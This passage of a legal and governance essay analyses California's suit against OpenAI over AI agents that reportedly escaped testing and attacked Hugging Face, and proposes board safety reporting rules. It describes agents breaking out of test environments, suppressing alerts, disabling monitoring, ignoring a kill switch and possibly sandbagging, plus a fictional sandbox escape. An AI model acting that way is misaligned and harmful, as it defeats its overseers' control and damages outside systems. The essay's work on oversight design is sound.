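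On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the for-profit OpenAI Group and its controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in state court in San Francisco. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* called this the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

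Several of California's allegations concern how OpenAI handled information about danger:

- It told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when its safeguards and monitoring were inadequate.
- In the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies.
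- It discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.
- It answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

California Attorney General Bonta also wrote in the complaint that OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly, according to NPR. His office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which seems to go further than OpenAI's admission. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been escapes that never reached anyone else's computer.

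Bonta later wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", in a newsletter covered by Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. In a Caremark claim, it would matter who saw them, because a warning that only an engineer noticed isn't a red flag for the directors. The words "ignored or missed" in the complaint also cover two different kinds of conduct, since an employee who misses a warning may be careless, while one who ignores it has at least understood that something is wrong.

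The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", which means it believes them but doesn't claim firsthand knowledge. Some have better support than others. According to NPR, OpenAI has admitted that it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The claim that its culture puts growth ahead of safety is much harder to verify from outside.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed the company's steps since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues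 OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* adds that OpenAI notified the affected organisations. On 16 September, OpenAI had also promised to disclose incidents even when their significance was uncertain. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Why a public nuisance suit is not a Caremark claim

California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It says the testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs any social value in testing unsafely. It also sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both claims concern what OpenAI did to people outside the company.

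A Caremark claim would concern what the directors did to OpenAI, and any damages would go to the company. If California wins, OpenAI will pay, and a stockholder could then try to recover that money from the directors by arguing that their bad faith caused the loss.

California also doesn't have to prove what any director was thinking. The law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, so an alert that went to one engineer may count against OpenAI. It wouldn't count against a director who never heard of it, unless the director had consciously avoided learning of such alerts. The directors could therefore defeat a Caremark claim even if California proved everything in its complaint.

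The remedies also differ. Boeing's stockholders obtained changes to its board through a settlement, whereas California wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Those penalties would total only $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, but it could count many more, such as one for each person misled. The testing order could matter most because it would change how OpenAI does its research.

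The advocacy groups sued four days before California did, also under the Unfair Competition Law, and are asking for an injunction. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. Their evidence includes an amended registration statement from Anthropic, a document that a company files before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If Anthropic lists its shares, many more people will be able to bring a derivative suit against its directors.

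These suits could still help stockholders. California can use the litigation to demand emails that stockholders can now rarely get under Section 220. The directors also know what the state alleges about OpenAI's monitoring. If agents escape again because of the same weaknesses, the directors will find it difficult to claim that nobody warned them. An unproven complaint is weaker than a regulator's finding, but a board acting in good faith would at least ask whether the allegations were true.

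### The suit against Alphabet's directors

Stockholders have brought a derivative suit in a California federal court against Alphabet's board over AI, though not over dangerous models. Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, reported on 12 November that the plaintiffs accuse the board of ignoring red flags. They allege that Google misled the public and unlawfully trained its models on creative works, images and voiceprints (recordings that can identify a person by voice). They say this led to a costly "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric information.

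This claim is in one respect easier to bring than one about an escaped agent. Copyright and biometric privacy laws already exist, so the plaintiffs can present the problem as a failure to obey the law rather than a business risk. Directors also tend to hear about major lawsuits against their company, which helps the plaintiffs with the second prong.

The lawsuit against Alphabet doesn't prove that the company broke the law. If Alphabet's lawyers told the board that the training was probably legal, the directors could reasonably have let it continue while the courts decided, much as Caremark's directors relied on expert advice. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show that the board knew the company was collecting voiceprints without the consent that the law clearly required.

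Alphabet faces a different kind of investor suit over its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* (Varona, 2026) describes a proposed class action claiming that Google's chief executive made the model seem on track when training results were disappointing. The investors seek compensation for their own losses from allegedly misleading statements, so the suit isn't an oversight claim.

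No Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI risk by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). There seems to have been no such ruling since, and no derivative suit over AI safety has appeared in the news. Records demands are harder to rule out, because a stockholder can send one privately and the public may hear about it only if the company refuses. The Alphabet suit may produce the first ruling on a board's oversight of AI, but that ruling would come from a federal judge applying Delaware law and wouldn't bind Delaware courts.

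### Did OpenAI's board have a system for this risk?

If a stockholder of OpenAI Group sued its directors over the Hugging Face attack, Delaware law would govern the directors' duties. In a separate complaint, the Florida Attorney General lists both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation as Delaware corporations.

The directors would probably first call the attack a business risk, since no statute told OpenAI how to isolate a test environment, just as none had told SolarWinds how to secure its software. The stockholder would answer that OpenAI's own agents carried out this break-in. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

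The directors could reply that computer-crime laws usually require intent and that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The stockholder's best answer may be California's SB 53, if the directors let the company break specific promises in its published safety framework. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but those may not be the same as the framework.

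On the first prong, the stockholder's strongest fact is that the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype not intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. All known uses of the Safety and Security Committee's powers concern releases. A committee that reviews models just before launch could do that job well and still never hear about a prototype that breaks out during a test. OpenAI also hasn't published a rule requiring managers to tell directors about such an escape.

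The stockholder could also point to the disputed report that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also gives the argument for the change, which is that a central risk team can end up filing warnings rather than acting on them, and moving its specialists into the teams that build models puts the analysis next to the engineering. A reorganisation in July can't explain why staff missed warnings in May or June.

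The directors would point out that the committee's job was never limited to releases. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would oversee "critical safety and security measures related to model development and deployment". The committee's chair has also testified that it often asked managers for more information. Under *Stone* and *TransUnion*, directors who make a real effort aren't liable merely because their system turns out to have a gap.

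The outcome on this prong might depend on how narrowly a court defines the risk. If the mission-critical risk is AI safety in general, OpenAI plainly had a committee for it. If the risk is that agents might escape during internal tests, the stockholder could compare the committee to Boeing's audit committee, which covered risk in general but allegedly not aircraft safety. The broader definition seems more likely to prevail, because courts let boards decide how to organise their oversight. The directors' defence would be much weaker if the committee's papers contained nothing about internal testing. The directors would also have to show that they relied on the committee, since it belongs to the Foundation's board rather than their own.

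### Did the directors ignore a warning?

A claim under Caremark's second prong looks weak for the months before the attack. Employees saw signs of trouble, but nothing public shows that any reached a director.

The Australian incident in June could change this because, as in the later attack, OpenAI's models reached outside systems without permission. If managers told the directors about it that month and the directors asked for nothing, the stockholder would have a clear and closely related red flag. If OpenAI discovered it only while reviewing old activity after July, it wouldn't help the stockholder. The same applies to the 80 episodes that OpenAI reported to California, so their dates matter more than their number.

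After 20 July the directors can't say they had no warning. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The company's response looks better than Boeing's after the Lion Air crash, when the directors put off an investigation until the regulators had finished. OpenAI started a review within days, overseen by a board committee. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, as OpenAI (2026) announced. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood published their own analysis on the same day as the company's.

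The stockholder would argue that the danger continued. In September OpenAI paused training after another agent got past several safeguards and, according to Tom's Hardware, didn't respond to a "kill switch". In early October, according to the Associated Press, it disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the directors knew by then that the new controls weren't working and let the same tests continue, the case would start to resemble Clovis, whose board allegedly saw bad figures and did nothing.

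The public evidence doesn't go that far. The pause was a response, even if it came late, and directors who approve a plan that fails haven't necessarily acted in bad faith. It's unclear who made these decisions. If the executives paused training on their own and told the directors afterwards, the pause is evidence that managers were responding, but it reveals little about the board. The second Boeing suit failed partly because managers were trying to fix the problems they reported, so OpenAI's directors would probably win on this record too. Their position would weaken with each similar escape that happened after they received a report that the controls had failed.

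The stockholder would also need to show that the board's inaction cost OpenAI money. Legal bills, penalties and delayed products could all count, but the harm to Hugging Face counts only to the extent that OpenAI has to pay for it.

### The documents that would decide it

| Document | Would help the stockholder if it showed | Would help the directors if it showed |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's written consent from 2024 and the contract between the Foundation and the company | Nobody had to tell directors about incidents in internal tests | Managers had to report them by a deadline |
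| Committee minutes and papers, May to July 2026 | No mention of internal testing, or a clear warning that drew no response | Regular reports on testing, with questions and follow-up |
| Minutes of OpenAI Group's board for the same months | The committee's findings never reached the directors who are being sued | The committee reported to them regularly |
| OpenAI's records of the 80 or more episodes | Directors heard about several similar escapes before July | Most were harmless, or staff found them only afterwards |
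| Staff messages about the early warning signs | An executive understood the danger and kept it from the board | Staff misread the signs |
| Board papers after 20 July 2026 | Directors learned that new controls had failed and let testing continue | Directors set deadlines, checked results and stopped unsafe work |

A stockholder would struggle to get all of these records. Under Section 220, they should be able to get the minutes of OpenAI Group's board and at least some of its papers. But the section generally covers only the company whose shares the stockholder owns and, in some cases, that company's subsidiaries. The committee's records belong to the Foundation, OpenAI Group's parent, so OpenAI Group might not have to hand them over unless it held copies. Staff messages are even harder to obtain under the 2025 amendments. California faces neither limit, because it has sued both organisations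 and can ask the court to order them to produce anything relevant to its claims.

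## What a board safety reporting system at an AI developer would contain

If stockholders sued over an escaped AI agent, much would depend on whether managers were required to tell the directors about it, and how soon. A board can set both requirements in advance in written rules. Delaware law requires only modest rules of this kind, and directors who also want to prevent harm need much more extensive ones.

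### What the law requires and what directors need

The legal minimum is a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and attend to it. Drawing on the second Boeing ruling, Debevoise advised boards to make someone clearly responsible for each mission-critical risk, maintain working procedures for escalating and fixing problems, and record directors' involvement as it happens. An AI developer could do this cheaply. It would need a board committee responsible for safety, a standing quarterly agenda item on safety, a written rule that managers must report serious safety matters, and minutes that show the directors following up.

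A two-page quarterly summary might satisfy a court but leave directors almost uninformed. Even Boeing's much fuller reports to directors apparently omitted the trouble with removing parts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding about Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures.

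Board papers are most useful when they reach directors in time to change a decision and are specific enough to prompt questions. Most of the design described below is good practice rather than a legal requirement.

### Four reports adapted from Boeing

Boeing's 2021 settlement required a board safety committee, officers who report to it, and an ombudsperson with direct access to it. An AI developer could copy all of these. Its head of safety would report to a committee of independent directors as well as to the chief executive, and staff could take a concern that had been neglected to someone outside the research and product teams.

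The four kinds of report that Boeing's committee received also have AI equivalents. The deadlines in the table are suggestions.

| Report, with Boeing's version | Author | Trigger and deadline | Recipient | Decision to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register (risk register report) | Head of safety | Every quarter, a week before the meeting | Safety committee; the full board gets the front page | For each risk over its limit: accept it, fix it by a date, or stop the work |
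| Incident report (in-service safety report) | Head of safety, based on an engineer's notice | Any event on a fixed list; notice within 24 hours, written report within 72 hours, causes within 30 days | Committee chair first, then the committee | Whether similar work may continue, and on what conditions |
| Safety programme report (implementation report) | Head of safety, with an internal auditor's comments | Twice a year | Committee and full board | Which weaknesses to fix, with what staff and money, and by when |
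| Release or training report (special attention report) | The team that ran the tests, with outside testers' own summaries | Five working days before a release, a large training run or wider internal use | Committee | Go ahead, go ahead with conditions, or wait |

The risk register lists serious risks, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, agents escaping from a test, or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). For each risk, it gives the person responsible, the latest measurement, the trend over the past year, a limit the committee agreed beforehand, and the date by which the current remedy should work. Without that date, managers can report new plans for years without results, as Boeing's did on wrongly certified work. A rule requiring a recorded decision on any risk that exceeded its limit for two quarters would have made Boeing's directors choose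 between adopting a new plan and continuing with the existing one.

A full register could run to hundreds of pages, and directors who receive all of it may miss the important risks. Boeing's defendants made a similar point in court, as Zurn noted: "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." A front page can list only the risks that are over their limit, getting worse or overdue for a remedy. The agreed limits, rather than managers, should determine what appears there, because a manager who picks the highlights can leave out embarrassing risks.

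Incident reports need a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of how serious an event is. The OpenAI employees who knew about the agents' message board apparently didn't raise the alarm. A list of observable events would make that decision for them:

- A model reaches a computer or account outside the limits of its task.
- A model obtains a password or permission that nobody gave it.
- A model evades, disables or deceives its monitoring.
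- An outsider gains access to an unreleased model.
- Someone skips or overrides a test that the company's safety framework requires.

The engineer's notice should go to several people at once, so that no single manager can hold it back. The head of safety's report then covers what the model did, how long it took anyone to notice, who was affected, whether the danger has stopped, and whether anything similar has happened before. It should also list what the staff don't yet know. The 24-hour limit matches Boeing's aim and means directors learn of an emergency no later than the state does under the new AI laws.

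The safety programme report covers how well the company finds dangers. It states which required tests staff ran on time, ran late or skipped, who granted exceptions, how many people work on safety, and what happened to employees' complaints. It should include the results of an anonymous staff survey alongside the number of complaints, which is ambiguous on its own, as it was at Boeing.

Developers also use AI to monitor AI, and a broken monitor produces no alerts. *Algorithmic Oversight*, law professor Matera's essay on boards and automated compliance, lists signs that the monitoring may be failing, including alert rates that stay stable for no clear reason and results that conflict with outside evidence such as whistleblowers' complaints. A more direct check is to stage escapes and count how many the monitor catches, much as Boeing left objects in aircraft to test its inspectors.

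### What an evaluation report should contain

The release or training report depends mainly on safety evaluations, which can be wrong. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) gives four reasons why a developer's own tests may mislead it. Each suggests something the report should be required to include.

| Why a test may mislead | What the report should include |
|---|---|
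| Staff never tested for the capability | A list of what they didn't test, and why |
| Results in a laboratory may not predict behaviour in the real world | How the test differed from real use, including the tools, time and skill available |
| The people who build a model often test it, and they want to release it | Who ran and interpreted the tests, and who disagreed |
| Most tests examine only behaviour, and a model might behave differently under test | Any sign that the model recognised the test or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging |

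The report should put each result beside the threshold that the company set before testing, so that nobody can move the threshold to fit the result. It should also give the uncertainty as a number where possible. For example, if a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A director who reads only "0 out of 20" could easily conclude that the model can't do the task.

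Directors also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw the capability out, including the hours of expert work, the number of attempts at each task, the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were off, and whether anyone trained it further for the task. The most informative detail may be whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped. If they were, the final score is a minimum, and someone with more time would probably get a higher one.

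Outside testers should send a one- or two-page report directly to the committee when they give staff their findings. Managers could attach a reply but not edit the testers' text. If the testers think they had too little time, or disagree that the model is below a threshold, the directors would read that in the testers' own words.

Unreliable evaluations are still worth sending to the board, because the committee has to decide whether to release a model when the score may be wrong. Weak evidence is a reason to require stronger safeguards or a smaller first release. For that decision, a statement that evaluators can't rule out a risk is more useful than a score that overstates their confidence.

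Most directors also lack the training to assess a test of a model's hacking or virology skills, but they may rely on experts. Matera adds that they should understand what they are relying on and check periodically that relying on it is still reasonable. A director who knows no biology can still ask what result would have led the staff to recommend a delay, or why the outside testers disagree. Two or three specialists on the committee would help, as would a budget for an adviser the committee chooses, though Clovis's directors had expertise and allegedly still failed to act.

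### Models used only inside the company

A committee that reviews only releases can miss a research prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside checks mostly don't cover the risks of internal use either. Kierans and colleagues describe the worry that companies will use their most advanced models internally for long periods to build the next ones, giving them wide permissions and less and less human supervision.

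The review should therefore start when a model gains power inside the company. The main occasions are its first use with internet access, its first long unsupervised task, and its first permission to change the code that trains its successors. Stanford Law School's post on self-improving AI suggests a question any director could ask managers: can the system change its own code or training without a person reviewing each important change, and could the company reconstruct those changes afterwards? The post recommends human approval for sensitive actions, a closed environment to contain the system, and logs that nobody can alter. The programme report could cover all of these.

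SB 53 already requires large developers to give California summaries of their assessments of internal use. Sending the same assessments to the committee would take almost no extra work.

A board can't approve every internal model, because models change faster than directors meet. Using 2024 data, Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days. A committee that meets every two months could keep up with those releases, but not with internal versions and permissions, which staff may change in an afternoon. The committee can instead approve conditions for using models. For example, managers might freely use any model to write code that a person reviews, but need the committee's approval before running one overnight with internet access. A breach of those conditions would count as an incident. For urgent decisions, the rules could let the chair and one other director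 act by telephone and report to the rest within a day.

### Who checks what managers report

In all four reports, most of the information still comes from managers, who may tell directors only what they want to hear. Schuett's remedy is internal audit, a team that checks whether a company's risk management works. The team reports to the board and is independent of senior management.

The idea is part of a common scheme called the Three Lines Model. The people who build and sell the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line, and they help and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line and examines the other two. Many companies also have a chief risk officer, the most senior executive for managing risk. At an AI developer, the chief risk officer might report that the risk of agents escaping is low. The head of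 internal audit might then tell the committee that the estimate is unreliable because nobody has tested the monitoring at night.

An auditor could also discover that staff are not following the safety framework when the board believes they are. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company complies only superficially. These checks matter most when the framework requires a pause, because the people involved then have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate.

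Gomez and colleagues work out what such a team could examine. They separate three levels:

- **The model.** Auditors check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are sound and whether safeguards block harmful requests. This is the most direct evidence, but it is expensive, can delay releases, and quickly goes out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards.
- **The systems around it.** Auditors check security, access, logging, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary technology auditors already have many of the skills needed, and the results last longer.
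- **Governance.** Auditors check who can stop a release, how warnings travel and who can override a decision. This costs the least and changes slowly.

After the incidents of 2026, the middle level looks like the best place to start, because scores on a model's abilities would not have shown that OpenAI's staff could miss an escape. A governance audit could have found that nobody was required to report an escape, but not that one was possible.

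Auditors need access to sensitive material, and every additional person with access makes a leak or theft more likely. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The company can then give each person only the access the task requires, for a limited time or in a secure room. Gomez and colleagues also recommend auditing different subjects on different schedules, since an annual check might be enough for a committee's powers but not for safeguards that attackers test every day.

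Experts broadly supported these ideas in a survey from April and May 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists from AI developers, universities and civil society. Of these, 51 replied, though some questions were optional.

| What AI developers should do | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an internal audit team that reports directly to the board | 44 of 51 (86%) | 3 | 0 |
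| Commission outside audits of their governance | 32 of 37 (86%) | 1 | 2 |
| Have a board risk committee | 30 of 37 (81%) | 2 | 4 |
| Have a chief risk officer | 30 of 38 (79%) | 1 | 4 |
| Treat internal use of models similarly to external release | 28 of 36 (78%) | 3 | 1 |

The survey shows that these proposals weren't fringe ideas even in 2023, but it is weak evidence that they work. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and that vague wording may have made agreement easy. They didn't ask respondents for reasons, and respondents agreed with nearly all of the 50 practices listed. Studies of other industries, which Schuett cites, link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but fraud is a much more familiar problem than a model that behaves differently when tested.

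Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows people down, that few candidates know both auditing and AI, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors. The committee can reduce that influence by appointing the head of audit, setting their pay and approving any dismissal. It can also compare the auditors' findings with those of outsiders. The same protections would help a chief risk officer, who would also need staff and authority to be effective. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 only 25% on this point because its framework names several managers with related jobs but no risk officer.

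Safety staff need a way to reach directors that doesn't pass through their managers. The committee could meet alone with the head of safety at every meeting and with a few working engineers twice a year. Schuett also proposes internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers. He imagines an engineer who thinks a model is starting to seek power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her. An auditor could take her evidence to the board without exposing secrets outside the company. She would still need to trust the auditor, which is a good reason to also keep an ombudsperson or an outside hotline.

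### Records and the fear of lawsuits

The two Boeing rulings suggest that directors have little reason to fear that detailed safety reports will become evidence against them personally, provided they act on what they read. Lawyers may still warn a board of this risk.

The company has more reason to worry, because people injured by its model can sue it for negligence, which doesn't require bad faith, and a memo about a known weakness would help their case. It may not be a defence that other developers took the same risk. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though sailing without one was common, and a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. But they also cite research on the nuclear industry, involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk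 can greatly reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. I think a developer is better off keeping the records, provided that it fixes the problems they reveal.

The minutes should record the directors' questions, the answers, the decision, the person responsible and the deadline. Requiring a decision on each report would make it harder for a company to withhold the report from stockholders under the amended Section 220, but it would also give honest directors better proof of what they did. Lawyers should put their advice in a separate document, so that directors can use the account of an incident in court without giving up legal privilege.

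### An invented example

Larkspur, the company in this example, is fictional, as are all the people and figures. It has adopted the rules described above. Forty copies of an unreleased model are taking a cybersecurity test on a network that staff believe has no internet connection.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 02:10 | One copy discovers that a server supplying software can reach the internet. It sends 312 requests to a payroll company's computers and downloads nine private files. |
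| 02:31 | Larkspur's monitoring software raises an alert in a queue that nobody watches at night. |
| 08:05 | An engineer reads the alert. By 08:20 she has stopped all forty copies and saved the logs. |
| 08:45 | She files a notice because the model reached a computer outside its task. It goes to the head of safety, the general counsel and the head of audit at once. |
| 13:00 | The head of safety sends the committee's chair a one-page summary. A product executive wants to call it a "network anomaly" and wait for the quarterly meeting. The rules don't allow this, so he adds his view as a comment. |
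| 14:30 | The general counsel tells the payroll company. |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | The committee holds a 45-minute call. A director asks whether other tests use the same server. Six do, and two are running. The committee orders managers to stop both. |
| Friday, 08:00 | The committee receives the written report, 45 minutes before the 72-hour deadline. |

According to the report, an engineer had opened the connection by mistake eleven days earlier. Logs from the past 90 days show three other attempts to get out. One succeeded for four minutes, and the person who checked it closed the case as a network fault. The staff still don't know whether the model copied the nine files anywhere else.

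Over the next few days the engineers close the connection, and the head of audit stages 20 escapes to test the monitoring software, which catches 17. When the committee meets the following Thursday, managers ask to restart everything. The head of safety wants to restart only the tests that don't involve hacking.

The committee adopts the head of safety's plan. Cybersecurity tests stay paused until the software catches all 20 escapes in a new trial, each within five minutes, and someone is on duty to read alerts at night. The committee will check progress in 14 days. One director votes to restart everything, and the minutes record his reasons. Software that misses about one escape in seven could still catch 20 out of 20, so the committee also orders a new trial every month.

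Under the legal minimum, the directors might have read about the escape two months later as "one containment problem, resolved". They would probably have had a good defence in court either way, because managers were dealing with it. But they could stop the two other tests only because they heard about the escape within a day. The rules didn't prevent the escape, and they failed to get an earlier four-minute escape reported, because the person who saw it didn't recognise it as an event on the list.
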